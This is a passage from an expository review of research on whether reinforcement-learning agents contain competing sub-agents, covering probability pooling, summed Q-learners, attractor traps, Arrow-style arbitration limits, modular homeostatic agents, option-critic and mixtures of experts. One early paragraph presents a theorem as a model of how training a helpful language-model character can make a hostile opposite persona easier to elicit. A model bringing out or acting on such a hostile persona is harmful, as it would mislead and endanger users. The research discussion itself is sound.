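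Suppose, with invented numbers, that David and John each choose pepperoni 70% of the time. David chooses anchovy 29.9% of the time and mushroom 0.1%, while John chooses mushroom 29.9% of the time and anchovy 0.1%. With equal weights, linear pooling gives 70% pepperoni, 15% anchovy and 15% mushroom. David's expected utility falls from −0.62 to −1.47 because he now gets mushroom 15% of the time, and John's falls by the same amount because he gets anchovy as often. Logarithmic pooling gives 95% pepperoni and raises each one's expected utility from −0.62 to −0.53.

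Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that this difference between linear and logarithmic pooling holds in general. Under linear pooling, no group can make one member better off without making another worse off. Under logarithmic pooling, all the members can gain, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. With two outcomes and two members who disagree, the pooled probability always falls between theirs. If one member chooses A 60% of the time and the other 90%, the group chooses it about 79% of the time, which makes the first member better off and the second worse off.

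Even with three outcomes, mutual gain is far from guaranteed. If David and John each chose their own favourite 29% of the time and the other's 1% of the time instead of 0.1%, both would lose by pooling. For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets everyone gain. A member that gains may itself consist of smaller members that lose. If all the members strictly gain, then after a small change to the group's behaviour, the group can still be divided into members that all gain.

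Much of a member's measured gain from pooling comes from the group being more decisive than the member was, and has little to do with cooperation. In the example, David could do even better by leaving the group and always choosing pepperoni, which would give him a utility of −0.36.

Another theorem concerns a group whose behaviour must stay nearly the same while one member's influence increases. If the other members that pull in the same direction keep their influence, members that pull the opposite way have to gain some to cancel the increase. Lee, Kondor and Ngo offer this as a model of a pattern that people have reported in language models, where training a helpful character seems to make its hostile opposite easier to bring out. If training can change the model's behaviour a lot, the conclusion no longer follows, because the helpful part can grow without any hostile part growing to balance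 it.

The theory describes a single choice at a fixed moment. It leaves out learning, a series of trades and the possibility that members plan, so we can't use it to tell whether reward would produce the members. We also can't use it to identify them. Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that any agent can be split into any number of different members whose pooled probabilities exactly reproduce the agent's behaviour, and they acknowledge that these members need not correspond to any circuit inside a network.

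## Experiments with agents built from separate learners

Nobody can reliably identify an agent's parts from its behaviour, but engineers can build an agent whose parts they already know. They put several learners in one body, give each its own reward, and choose how to settle conflicts between them. They can then measure how well this divided agent performs and compare it with an undivided one on the same task. These experiments can't show whether training would divide a single learner, because the designers made the division themselves.

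### Adding up the learners' estimates

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described the kind of arbitration that most later experiments use. Each learner has its own reward and learns its own Q-function. At every step, an arbitrator adds up the learners' Q-values for each available action and takes the action with the highest total.

Learners that score every action give an arbitrator more information than learners that only recommend one. Suppose a rabbit smells food to the north, where there is also a wolf. Its food learner rates north at 1.0, east at 0.9 and south at 0, while its wolf learner rates south at 1.0, east at 0.9 and north at 0. East has the highest total, 1.8, although neither learner rates it highest. An arbitrator that received only each learner's top-rated direction would have to choose between north and south.

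Whether the totals lead to good decisions depends on which future each learner evaluates. In Watkins and Dayan's Q-learning rule, the estimate for an action assumes that the learner's own favourite action will come next, as if that learner were about to take control of the body. A rule called Sarsa uses the action that the agent really takes next, which is a′ in this formula:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) ]

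Russell and Zimdars showed that the whole agent can reach an optimal policy if every learner uses Sarsa, but behaves worse overall if the learners use Q-learning separately. Sarsa learners all evaluate the policy the agent actually follows, and estimates for a single policy add up exactly, like the rat's food and shock values. The arbitrator therefore chooses as a monolithic agent would. Separate Q-learners' estimates don't add up in this way, because each learner evaluates a different policy and the agent can follow only one.

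### Three rewards and no movement

Suppose an agent stands where three short arms meet. A reward of 1 lies one step along each arm, and the agent can collect each reward once. It has one learner per reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A Q-learner values a step onto its own reward at 1. It values staying put at 0.9, because the agent could still collect the reward on the next step. It values a step onto another arm at 0.81, because the agent would have to come back first, delaying the reward by two steps. The table compares these estimates with those of learners that evaluate the agent's actual behavior, which is to visit the arms in order.

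| Policy each learner evaluates | Action | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own best policy | Step onto arm 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 2.62 |
| Its own best policy | Stay | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.70 |
| The agent's actual policy | Step onto arm 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 2.47 |
| The agent's actual policy | Stay for one step | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 2.22 |

With Q-learners, the total for stepping onto any arm is 2.62 and the total for staying is 2.70, so the agent never moves. Staying forever is worth 0, while collecting all three rewards would be worth about 2.47. Further learning never corrects the mistake, because each time the agent stays, every learner updates its estimate for staying towards 0.9 times the value of its own best next step, and that product is still 0.9.

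Sarsa learners that started with the same numbers would escape. With a learning rate of 0.1, Sarsa multiplies the estimate for staying by 0.99 whenever one step of staying follows another. After three such updates, the total has dropped from 2.70 to just under 2.62, and the agent starts down one of the arms.

In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) call a state like this an attractor, meaning that the highest total for any action is less than γ times the sum of the learners' individual best values. Here the highest total is 2.62, which is less than 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. In their example, which is nearly the same, an agent in a grid has fruit on three sides and a wall on the fourth, and it walks into the wall indefinitely.

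Whether the agent gets trapped depends on how much the learners value future reward. With three arms, the agent stays put whenever γ is above 0.5. With n arms, the threshold is 1/(n − 1), so a fourth arm lowers it to one third. With two arms, there is no trap for any γ below 1, because 1 + γ² is always more than 2γ. Laroche and colleagues prove more generally that there are no attractors if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and γ is at most 1/(number of actions − 1).

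This agent can get stuck even when one option is better than the other, unlike the donkey of the old paradox, which starves because it is as thirsty as it is hungry. Suppose one goal is worth 3 and another is worth 1, and achieving either ends the task. With γ = 0.9, the learners' values for waiting add up to 0.9 × (3 + 1) = 3.6, which is more than the 3 available at once, so the agent waits forever. Making its choices partly random doesn't fix this. Removing the option to stand still doesn't either, because the agent may then wander through a set of such states without achieving either goal.

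In the three-arm case the agent follows a dominated strategy, because every learner ends up with nothing even though visiting the arms in any order would have given each one something. The result resembles the pizza committee that never leaves its current pizza, except that no learner has a veto. It also shows a limit of Harsanyi's theorem about adding up utilities. The theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but these learners' estimates rest on three incompatible predictions about where the agent will go next.

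### A maze with fruit and ghosts

Laroche and colleagues tested these ideas in a game called Pac-Boy. The maze has 76 positions, and at the start each of 75 positions has a 50% chance of containing a fruit. The agent gets a reward of 1 for eating a fruit and -10 for touching either of the two wandering ghosts. The game ends when all the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. The full game has about 10^28 possible states, but a learner responsible for one fruit only has to track the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, which makes at most 152 combinations.

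They gave each possible fruit position its own learner and varied what the learners assumed about later steps:

| Assumption about later steps | Discount | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| The learner will be in control | 0.4 | Played almost optimally |
| The learner will be in control | 0.9 | Went to the middle of the maze and stopped until a ghost came close |
| Every action is equally likely | 0.9 | Avoided fruit near ghosts and rarely finished |
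| The agent will follow its actual policy | 0.9 | Played almost optimally |

The agent had learned to dodge ghosts well, but it stopped in the middle because its learners favored moves toward fruit in too many different directions. An onlooker might mistake this for timidity or indecision.

Assuming that every later action is equally likely prevents attractors, because the learners then all evaluate the same random policy. But it also makes the agent too cautious. On a narrow bridge ten steps long, where half the possible moves lead over the edge, an agent moving at random would survive about one crossing in a thousand. The learners would therefore keep the agent off the bridge, even though it could walk straight across.

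Short-sighted learners also avoid the trap, but they can barely detect distant rewards. At a discount of 0.4, a fruit ten steps away counts for 0.00026, compared with 0.39 at a discount of 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted learners could not detect fruit beyond a certain distance. Learners that evaluated the agent's actual policy did better than the short-sighted ones, even when their noise had a hundred times the variance.

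Evaluating the actual policy therefore looks like the best choice, but a fruit learner then has to predict where the agent will go next, which requires information about the other fruit and the ghosts. The proof that the agent becomes optimal requires every learner to observe the complete state, which loses much of the simplification gained by dividing the task. A learner that distinguishes only 152 combinations can only approximate what the arbitrator will do. In Pac-Boy the approximations were good enough, although the agent had some trouble with the last few fruits.

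Learners that each assume they are in control have an advantage during learning, because they have less to learn. The true value of a position with five fruits depends on the best of 120 possible orders for collecting them, while a single fruit learner only needs the distance to its own fruit. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid by training neural networks on the correct values for 1,000 positions. The networks learned the separate values so much more easily that agents using them played better, even though an agent that knew the true values exactly would play much better than one that added up the separate values. A divided agent can therefore do better than an undivided one in practice, as long as experience is scarce and the discount is low enough to avoid the trap.

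### Rewards on different scales

Adding up estimates makes sense only if one unit of food reward is worth one unit of safety reward. Suppose a rabbit's food learner estimates a value of 1.0 for approaching some food and 0.8 for retreating, while its wolf learner estimates 0.5 and 0.6. The totals are 1.5 for approaching and 1.4 for retreating, so the rabbit approaches. If we multiply the wolf learner's rewards by 10, its estimates become 5 and 6. Their ratio is the same, but the totals are now 6.0 and 6.8, so the rabbit retreats.

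Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, set out an argument by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006) that no arbitrator can handle this perfectly. It relies on Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with learners as the voters and actions as the candidates. An ideal arbitrator would meet five conditions:

- It works for any set of learners.
- If every learner prefers some action, the arbitrator chooses that action.
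- A learner's preference between two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available, so it can't gain influence by misreporting its ranking.
- Multiplying one learner's values by a constant doesn't change the choice.
- No learner always gets its way.

If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator can meet all five conditions. Adding up the values fails the fourth, as the rabbit shows. Majority voting meets the fourth because it ignores the size of the values, but it can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose an animal's hunger ranks a berry patch first, a stream second and its burrow third. Its thirst ranks the stream first, the burrow second and the berries third, and its fear ranks the burrow first, the berries second and the stream third. Two of the three prefer the berries to the stream, two prefer the stream to the burrow, and two prefer the burrow to the berries. The animal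 as a whole therefore has the kind of cyclic preferences that cost the academic $60, even though each part's ranking is consistent.

The theorem rules out an arbitrator that works for every possible set of learners. A particular set may never produce a cycle, such as when its members seldom disagree. The problem mostly disappears if the learners share one reward signal, because their values are then in the same unit. It is most serious when the learners have separate teaching signals, as mice seem to have for threat and water, because something then has to determine how much a unit of one value is worth in units of the other.

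Simpkins and Isbell measured the effect of mismatched reward scales. They simulated a rabbit in a 5 × 5 grid with one wolf and one piece of food at a time. The food learner got 1 for eating and −0.1 for each step without food, while the wolf learner got −1 for being caught and 0.1 for each safe step. They scored the rabbit's overall performance separately from these rewards, giving 1 for eating, 0.5 for an uneventful step and 0 for meeting the wolf. When they multiplied the wolf learner's rewards by 10, a rabbit that added up its Sarsa learners' values settled at a clearly lower score.

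They solved this by making the arbitrator a learner too. Its reward is the score, and it learns which of the two learners to follow in each situation, choosing the wolf learner when the wolf is near and the food learner otherwise. This rabbit scored about as well as the one that added up values on matching scales, and the tenfold increase didn't affect it. In terms of Arrow's conditions, the arbitrator is a dictator. It also rules out compromises, because it always takes the action that one learner rates highest, so in the earlier example it could never send the rabbit east.

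A rabbit built this way is less divided than it looks, because the arbitrator's single value function determines which learner the rabbit follows. The agent's coherence therefore depends on the arbitrator, and the learners mostly supply it with options. The arbitrator may have to observe the whole situation, which has 15,625 possible arrangements of rabbit, wolf and food, while each learner handles 625.

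Payments between the sub-agents are another way to make their claims comparable. AIhub's *Decentralized reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a society of simple agents that trade with one another, and reports a proof that a particular incentive mechanism is optimal for a collective objective. As with the learned arbitrator, an engineer has to choose that objective.

In *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2025) make the more radical proposal of abandoning reward altogether. They argue that maximising reward conflicts with modularity, because a value function for the combined problem becomes unreliable as soon as the reward or the world changes. In their design, each part learns a policy for one goal and predicts when it will reach that goal and how likely it is to do so without breaking a constraint.

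Suppose an animal has a 20% chance of finding water on every step and, independently, a 5% chance of being caught by a lion. On each step, it finds water safely with probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19 and continues searching with probability 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. Its overall chance of finding water safely is 0.19 / (1 − 0.76), or about 79%. If it then has a 50% chance of finding food, its chance of finding both is about 40%.

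Probabilities like these can be compared without an exchange rate, and the planner that orders the goals accounts for the policies running one after another, so it would handle the three arms correctly. But a probability of success doesn't determine which goal is worth pursuing. Ringstrom and Schrater decide that using empowerment, a measure of how much an agent can influence its future. This amounts to giving the whole agent its own standard for choosing goals.

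### Four needs in one body

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg and colleagues at Princeton compared a divided agent with a monolithic one. Their agent lives in a square grid ten steps wide. The grid has four resources, which we can think of as food, water, warmth and company, each concentrated around a different corner. The agent starts in the middle, moves one step at a time in any of four directions, and sees only the resources in the 3 × 3 block of cells around it.

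It also perceives four internal levels, one for each resource. A level rises when the agent enters a cell containing that resource, and otherwise falls by 0.004 per step. All four start at 0.5, and the agent should keep each at 5, where a level that is too high is as bad as one that is too low. The agent has one life of 30,000 steps and has to learn while its levels run down.

The monolithic agent is a single neural network that estimates one Q-function. Its reward is the reduction in a combined measure of need, D, where h₁ to h₄ are the four levels:

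D = √( |5 − h₁|⁴ + |5 − h₂|⁴ + |5 − h₃|⁴ + |5 − h₄|⁴ )

reward = D before the step − D after it

The modular agent has four smaller networks, one for each need. Network i gets a reward based on its own level alone:

Dᵢ = √( |5 − hᵢ|⁴ ) = (5 − hᵢ)²

rewardᵢ = Dᵢ before the step − Dᵢ after it

All four networks receive the same input as the single network. The agent adds up their Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Both agents have about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, so neither has more capacity. The experimenters chose a discount of 0.5 because the single network did best with it, which if anything favoured that network. The four networks are Q-learners, so the guarantee of optimal behaviour for Sarsa learners doesn't apply to them.

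The agents differed most in how much random exploration they needed. A reinforcement learner usually starts by taking many actions at random, since otherwise it may settle for the first good thing it finds. Dulberg and colleagues reduced the share of random actions from 100% to 1% over a period that ranged from one step to 10,000 steps (a third of the agent's life). The single network did better the longer this period lasted. The length made little difference to the modular agent, which did at least as well with a one-step period as the best single networks.

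They explain this by pointing out that one network's exploitation serves as exploration for the others. Suppose the water network has already learned the way to the water and the food network has learned nothing. When the agent is thirsty, the water network's large values determine the agent's path, which exploits what that network has learned. The path also takes the agent to places the food network's values would not have led it to, and the food network learns from whatever food the agent passes on the way. This is possible because Q-learning lets a network learn from a step regardless of which network's values led to it. As the water level recovers, another network's values become the largest and send the agent somewhere else.

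This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out another one: several networks might explore well just because their early errors differ, even if they all had the same goal. Laroche and colleagues note that an earlier method, bootstrapped DQN, encourages exploration by using multiple estimates of a single Q-function. According to *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025), collections of different value functions or policies also help a learner adapt to new data without losing what it already knows. The parts of such a collection can all serve one goal, which makes them modules. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train all four of the Princeton networks on the combined reward. If they still explored without help, the separate needs would not be what causes the exploration.

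### A need stuck at 20

Dulberg and colleagues also tested how the agents coped with a sudden change. Halfway through the agent's life, they fixed one of its internal levels at 20, far above anything it had encountered, to see whether the agent would keep looking after its other three needs. In 50 runs of each agent, the modular agents continued almost as before, but the monolithic agents' levels were badly disturbed and didn't clearly recover.

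The modular agent comes closer to having sub-agents than most systems considered so far. Each network has its own standard of success and can head for its resource from many starting points. When the agent's actions stopped affecting one need, the other networks kept working, which is close to passing the removal test. It is less clear whether a network would persist when that harms the agent as a whole, although Q-learners in an attractor do.

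However, the two reward formulas explain at least some of the difference. A level fixed at 20 is 15 away from its target, and 15⁴ is 50,625, so the combined measure D can't fall below √50,625, or 225, whatever the agent does. Suppose one of the other needs improves from 1 unit away to exactly on target, with the remaining two already satisfied. Before the level was fixed, and with the fourth need also satisfied, the monolithic agent would have earned a reward of 1 for this improvement. With the level fixed at 20, it earns √50,626 − √50,625, or about 0.002, which is about 450 times smaller. The separate network's reward for the same improvement is still 1.

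A network that has learned to predict rewards around 1 will have great difficulty learning from rewards around 0.002. So the experiment changed both the number of learners and the reward formula. A better comparison would give the single network the plain sum of the four separate rewards. It would then also receive 1 for the improvement, and any remaining difference would have to come from dividing the agent into separate learners. The formulas differ in ordinary conditions too. If one need is 4 units from its target and another is 2, a small improvement to the first earns eight times as much reward as an equal improvement to the second under the combined formula, but only twice as much under the separate ones.

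*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) extended the work to a variety of environments. Modular agents again explored without random actions and coped better with changing environments. They also continued to do well as the number of needs increased. The paper's analysis attributes the last two advantages to the built-in exploration and to more efficient representation. If each internal level is divided into ten steps, four needs have 10,000 combinations and eight have 100 million, and a single value function may have to distinguish many of them. A network rewarded for one need can learn to ignore most of the others.

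The original experiment also avoided the conditions in which separate Q-learners do worst. At a discount of 0.5, a resource ten steps away counts for only 0.002, so when the agent is at one corner, the resource at the next corner has almost no effect on a network's values. The layout also helped, because any step from the middle of the square brings the agent closer to two corners and takes it further from the other two. If the needs are equally urgent, this is the same as the two-arm case, which has no trap at any discount. A harder test would place four resources directly north, south, east and west of a far-sighted agent.

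An agent also doesn't need separate learners to balance its needs. The single networks in the Princeton experiment reliably got to just below whatever target the experimenters set. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, trained one learner to keep two resources in balance while moving continuously through a simulated space and coping with tired muscles and lack of sleep. Its objective combined all its needs, and it learned for itself which was most urgent. Since both kinds of agent can balance their needs, the argument for dividing an agent rests on how fast and how robustly it learns.

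### Ms. Pac-Man

Dividing the learner has also helped in environments more complex than small grids. Ms. Pac-Man has more than 150 objects, including pellets to eat and ghosts that are deadly except for short periods when they become edible. The game was hard for learners with a single value function. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) reported above-human performance with a divided value function. They split the game's reward into components and trained a separate output of the network, called a head, on each. As in the Princeton agent, the program adds up the heads' values and takes the action with the highest total.

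A simpler experiment shows that the advantage comes from how the learner is trained. An agent collects five fruits in a 10 × 10 grid, where fruit can appear in ten places. Van Seijen and colleagues gave a standard learner and a divided one the same network, with ten heads whose outputs are added together. The learners differed only in training. The standard learner corrected the error in the total, while the divided learner corrected each head's error separately. The divided learner did clearly better.

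This is a matter of credit assignment. Suppose that for some step the head for fruit A predicts 0.9 and the head for fruit B predicts 0.3. The agent takes the step, eats fruit A, which is worth 1, and gets no further reward. The predicted total was 1.2 and should have been 1, so the standard learner lowers the total, which tends to lower both heads' predictions, even though head A's was already too low. Separate training raises head A's prediction towards 1 and lowers head B's towards 0.

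The division also lets the designer add knowledge. When van Seijen and colleagues let each head use only the agent's position and the presence of its own fruit, the divided learner improved further. The standard learner did worse with the same restricted network. Dulberg and colleagues gave every network all the inputs, so their modular agent did not have this advantage.

The heads are weaker candidates for sub-agents than the Princeton networks. In the fruit experiment they worked best when they evaluated a policy of moving at random, so each head estimated how soon random movement would lead to its fruit and did not plan a route. Van Seijen and colleagues note that the collection of agents can equally well be described as a single agent with several heads. They also accept that the summed values generally don't lead to an optimal policy, but prefer them because a network can learn them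 more easily.

The designers of all these systems decided in advance to give separate rewards for food and water, or for different fruits. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) instead studies the best possible behaviour for an agent with several internal needs. When resources are sparse, such an agent stocks up on one before going to look for others. Its behaviour can be broken down into a few simpler policies, each satisfying one need, and its internal state determines which one it follows. A small change in the target for a need can make the agent switch suddenly from one pattern of behaviour to another. A single Q-function could produce all of this behaviour, so researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it stores such policies separately.

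## Experiments on whether training creates or keeps separate sub-policies

The most direct test is to train a learner on one reward and check whether separate sub-policies form. Some researchers build a network with slots for several sub-policies and see whether training fills them with different behaviour. Others train an ordinary network without slots and then look inside it for sub-policies.

### Options that shrink or take over

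An option is a sub-policy with a rule for when it stops. A robot might have one option for reaching a door and another for opening it, with a higher-level policy that picks a new option whenever the current one ends. Most early methods required finding a useful subgoal for each option first. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) removed this step. The designer sets only the number of options, and the method learns the options, their stopping rules and the policy that chooses among them from the task's reward.

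The stopping rule depends on what the paper calls the option's advantage:

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

Here Q(s, o) is the estimated value of continuing with option o in state s, and V(s) is the value of choosing afresh. Training makes the option more likely to stop in that state if the advantage is negative, and more likely to continue if it is positive.

At first, training seemed to divide the agent's behavior into distinct options without a designer specifying the division. In a small environment of four connected rooms, options tended to stop near the doorways, although nobody had told the agent that doorways mattered. When the goal moved, the agent recovered faster than learners without options. In the Atari game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down.

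But the method tends to undo its own division of behaviour into options. Suppose two options are worth 5.0 and 4.9 in some state, and the higher-level policy always picks the better one. Then the state's value, V, is 5.0, and the options' advantages (their values minus V) are 0 and −0.1. No option can be worth more than the best option, so no advantage is ever positive. Training can therefore raise an option's probability of stopping but never lower it, and the options shrink towards a single step. Bacon and colleagues expected this, because an agent that makes a new choice at every step can already behave optimally. In their Atari experiments, they countered it by adding 0.01 to every advantage. In this example, that would make the better option more likely to continue and the worse one more likely to stop.

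Options can also fail in the opposite way, when a single option runs from start to finish. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) attributes this failure to the stopping rule too, because the rule suppresses whichever option starts out worse before that option has had enough practice to improve. The paper's remedy is an extra reward for options that behave differently from one another. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) shows a simulated path that uses three options when training goes well and only one when it doesn't. It also notes that both kinds of collapse turn the agent back into an ordinary reinforcement learner. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, describes finding a general remedy as an open problem.

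A single policy is enough for the best behaviour, so the task reward doesn't favour keeping separate sub-policies. Whether a learner keeps them depends on small biases in the training rule.

### A price on switching

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, gave the agent a reason to stay with an option by imposing a penalty η each time it switches. They argued that choosing an option takes computing time, whereas following one takes almost none. If an option continues with probability κ at each step, its average penalty per step is (1 − γκ)η. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is η per step for an option that always stops after one step, and about a ninth of that for one that continues 90% of the time.

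The stopping rule adds the cost to the advantage. With η = 0.2, the two options in the example above would have adjusted advantages of 0.2 and 0.1, so training would prolong both.

Without a switching cost, the options in Harb and colleagues' Atari agents soon stopped at every step. With one, they lasted. In Amidar, a game played on a grid of paths, the agent kept the same option along a stretch of path and usually changed at intersections, where it had a real choice to make. Many of the scores improved as well:

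| Game | No switching cost | Cost of 0.02 | Cost of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 512 | 880 | 854 |
| Asterix | 1,950 | 5,400 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 395 | 430 | 363 |
| Hero | 2,625 | 20,100 | 13,490 |

The benefit depends on tuning, though. In a second version, where the learner also accounted for the penalty on later switches, the smallest penalty tested reduced the score in Hero to zero.

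A real brain or robot has to spend time and energy on decisions, so a switching cost is realistic and could also keep an animal's habits separate. But it doesn't give the habits separate goals. Harb and colleagues show that the task reward and the switching cost combine into one reward, which every option learns to increase. For example, an option that runs along a corridor to the next intersection is a separate module because deciding only at intersections saves effort.

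### Options as spare copies

Bacon and colleagues' agents learned faster in the four rooms when they had more options, and many later researchers built on that result. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested whether the benefit came from dividing behaviour into longer stretches by forcing every option to stop after one step. The table gives the average number of steps the trained agents needed to reach the goal, counting a failure as 1,000 steps. In the last column, the options also took some random actions during training, but not during the test.

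| Number of options | Learned stopping rule | Forced to stop every step | Forced to stop, with random actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 963 | 963 | 37 |
| 2 | 821 | 822 | 45 |
| 4 | 377 | 384 | 55 |
| 8 | 117 | 122 | 85 |

The first two columns are almost the same, so the improvement can't come from options that last. The third column suggests that it comes from exploration, since one option was enough to solve the task once the agent explored, and adding more options then made the agent slower.

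Liu and Jing trace the problem to the size of the learning steps inside each option. Suppose an option starts with four equally likely actions. If the first estimate rates one of them 0.008 above average, a single update raises its probability from 25% to about 71%. A difference of 0.032 raises it to 99.9%. The option then rarely tries other actions in that state, so it gets too little data to correct a wrong estimate. They call this policy necrosis.

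In one version of the task, half of all moves sent the agent to a random place. A typical option had settled on a wrong action in about 59% of states, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of states in which *every* option was wrong fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight. If the options had failed independently, it would have fallen to about 1.5%. The extra options were useful because they failed in different states, so the higher-level policy could often pick one that worked. With eight options, though, it still picked a bad one in 43% of states when a good one was available.

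So this learner ended up with sub-policies that disagreed, and it performed better with them. The disagreements were leftover mistakes, as in Bisin and Iantchev's model of a modular brain, where a second adviser limits the damage done by a broken one. All the options had the same doorway as their goal, but an observer who saw two of them output opposite directions could easily mistake this for a conflict of goals.

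The result comes mostly from one small world, and the original settings make learning unusually abrupt. But in a neural-network version of the task, with continuous movement and a much less abrupt policy, a single option also failed without enough exploration and improved greatly with it. The result also makes it more plausible that Dulberg's four networks explored well because of differences in their errors rather than their needs.

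### Sub-policies that pay for information

Goyal, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) removed the higher-level policy in *Reinforcement Learning with Competitive Ensembles of Information-Constrained Primitives*. Their agent has several sub-policies, called primitives, and training penalizes each one for the information it takes in about the current state. The primitive that takes in the most information is the most likely to act.

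Each primitive k first compresses its view of the state into a short code. Its information cost L_k measures how far that code departs from random noise that says nothing about the state. The agent then turns the costs into weights and uses them to divide the reward r:

α_k = exp(L_k) / Σ_j exp(L_j)

r_k = α_k · r

For example, suppose two primitives use 2 and 1 units of information, and the reward is 10. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so they receive 7.3 and 2.7, minus a penalty for the information they use. A primitive that uses a lot of information everywhere is penalized too heavily, and one that uses none gets little reward. Each does best by using information only in situations where it can reliably earn reward.

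To prevent collapse, Goyal and colleagues also added a penalty equal to the weighted average of the information costs, Σ α_k L_k, so that no primitive would stay active all the time. In the example the penalty is 1.73. It would be 1.5 if the same total cost were split equally, with 1.5 for each primitive.

With these terms in place, the primitives specialised. Four of them learned to make a simulated two-legged figure copy recordings of people walking, running, jumping and doing flips, and each became active in its own cluster of situations. In a simpler task with two primitives, both stayed in use throughout training. The primitives were also useful elsewhere. Goyal and colleagues made four copies of a policy that could already walk like an ant, then trained them together in a maze with several possible goals. They reached the goal much more often than the alternatives:

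| Method | 3 possible goals | 10 possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 11% | 4% |
| Option-critic | 18% | 7% |
| Sub-policies with a learned high-level policy | 21% | 11% |
| Primitives that pay for information | 68% | 40% |

The four copies began as identical policies, so any difference between them in the maze came from training. The designers created the pressure to differ by calculating rewards and penalties separately for each primitive.

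That account could create a conflict of interest. Suppose both primitives can handle a situation equally well, and each has an information cost of 1 and receives 5 of the 10 units of reward. If one raises its information cost to 2, its share rises to 7.3, although the agent as a whole earns no more than before. The primitive gains by displacing the other as long as the extra unit of information reduces its payoff by less than 2.3, though the penalty against collapse weakens this incentive. Its standard of success would then differ from the whole agent's reward, which is the first test for a sub-agent. However, the experiments measured success rates and specialisation. They did not check whether any primitive took over situations at the agent's expense, or whether a primitive could find another way to get its reward when the usual way was blocked.

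### Experts inside one network

A mixture of experts is a network with several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sets how much each contributes to the result. Mixtures of experts are common in language models. Larger networks normally made game-playing agents perform worse, but adding experts let the agents benefit from the extra size. The obvious explanation was that the experts had learned different jobs.

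In *Don't flatten, tokenize! Unlocking the key to SoftMoE's efficacy in deep RL*, Sokar, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) found that this explanation was wrong for the agent they studied most closely. On 20 Atari games, one expert four times as wide did about as well as four ordinary experts, and the result held when they extended the test to 60 games. Performance also barely changed when they removed any need to specialise by giving every expert enough room to process the whole input. They found no evidence of specialisation and concluded that most of the experts were redundant.

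The gain came mainly from keeping the features for each part of the screen together, as the version with experts does. An ordinary network breaks the picture into a grid of features and then flattens the grid into one long list. When Sokar and colleagues made a similar change to a network without experts, it improved too. One older learning method was an exception. The enlarged expert didn't help it, but four experts hadn't helped it much either.

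Experts do specialise when the tasks are different enough. In *Mixture of Experts in a Mixture of RL settings*, Willi, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2024) trained agents on simple versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Asterix, using three experts, each a complete network. When the agent trained on all three games together, a learned router did about as well as a fixed rule that gave each game its own expert. The router also tended to favour particular experts. When the agent trained on each game for 10 million steps before moving to the next, the fixed rule did best. The learned router still beat an ordinary network, but it did not retain earlier skills well.

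Further results cast doubt on whether the specialisation mattered much. When Willi and colleagues added a term that made the router use its experts more evenly, specialisation fell but performance hardly changed. Giving the router the game's identity made performance slightly worse. In single games, the experts did not significantly improve performance overall.

Specialised experts can also divide a job by stage rather than by goal. *Expertise need not monopolize* (2025) describes a robot controller in which one expert became more active whenever the robot was positioning an object over its target and releasing it, whichever task it was doing. Such an expert handles a step that many tasks share and doesn't compete with the rest of the controller over which goal to pursue.

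Perhaps these tasks didn't reward specialisation enough. In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) tested networks on artificial problems where they knew in advance how the work should be divided. A problem might give the network two numbers and a signal indicating which rule to apply, so that 1 and 2 should produce 3 under addition and 2 under multiplication. The network had as many modules as there were rules. The problems had known correct answers, so the networks didn't learn from reward or need to explore.

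Even so, training often failed to find the division. In one example from Mittal and colleagues, one module was never active and another handled two rules. Networks that were forced to use one module per rule did best, while those that had to discover the division did only slightly better than a single undivided network. Specialisation helped a lot when there were many rules but little when there were few. Training can therefore miss a division that is available, useful and simple to describe. This weakens any argument that learners will have sub-agents just because sub-agents are useful.

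A single network can work better than separate ones when the tasks have a lot in common. Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, trained a simulated robot arm to reach, push, lift and stack. A single network that took the current goal as an input learned these skills in about 250,000 attempts. Separate networks for each kind of goal needed about 450,000, even though they shared their experience. Colas and colleagues suggest that the single network could reuse what it learned from one skill in the others, since every skill requires control of the gripper. They add that a single network is more likely to forget a skill while practising another. Dulberg's comparison favoured separate networks, but there the agent's needs led it to different corners and had less in common.

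### A maze network with two destinations

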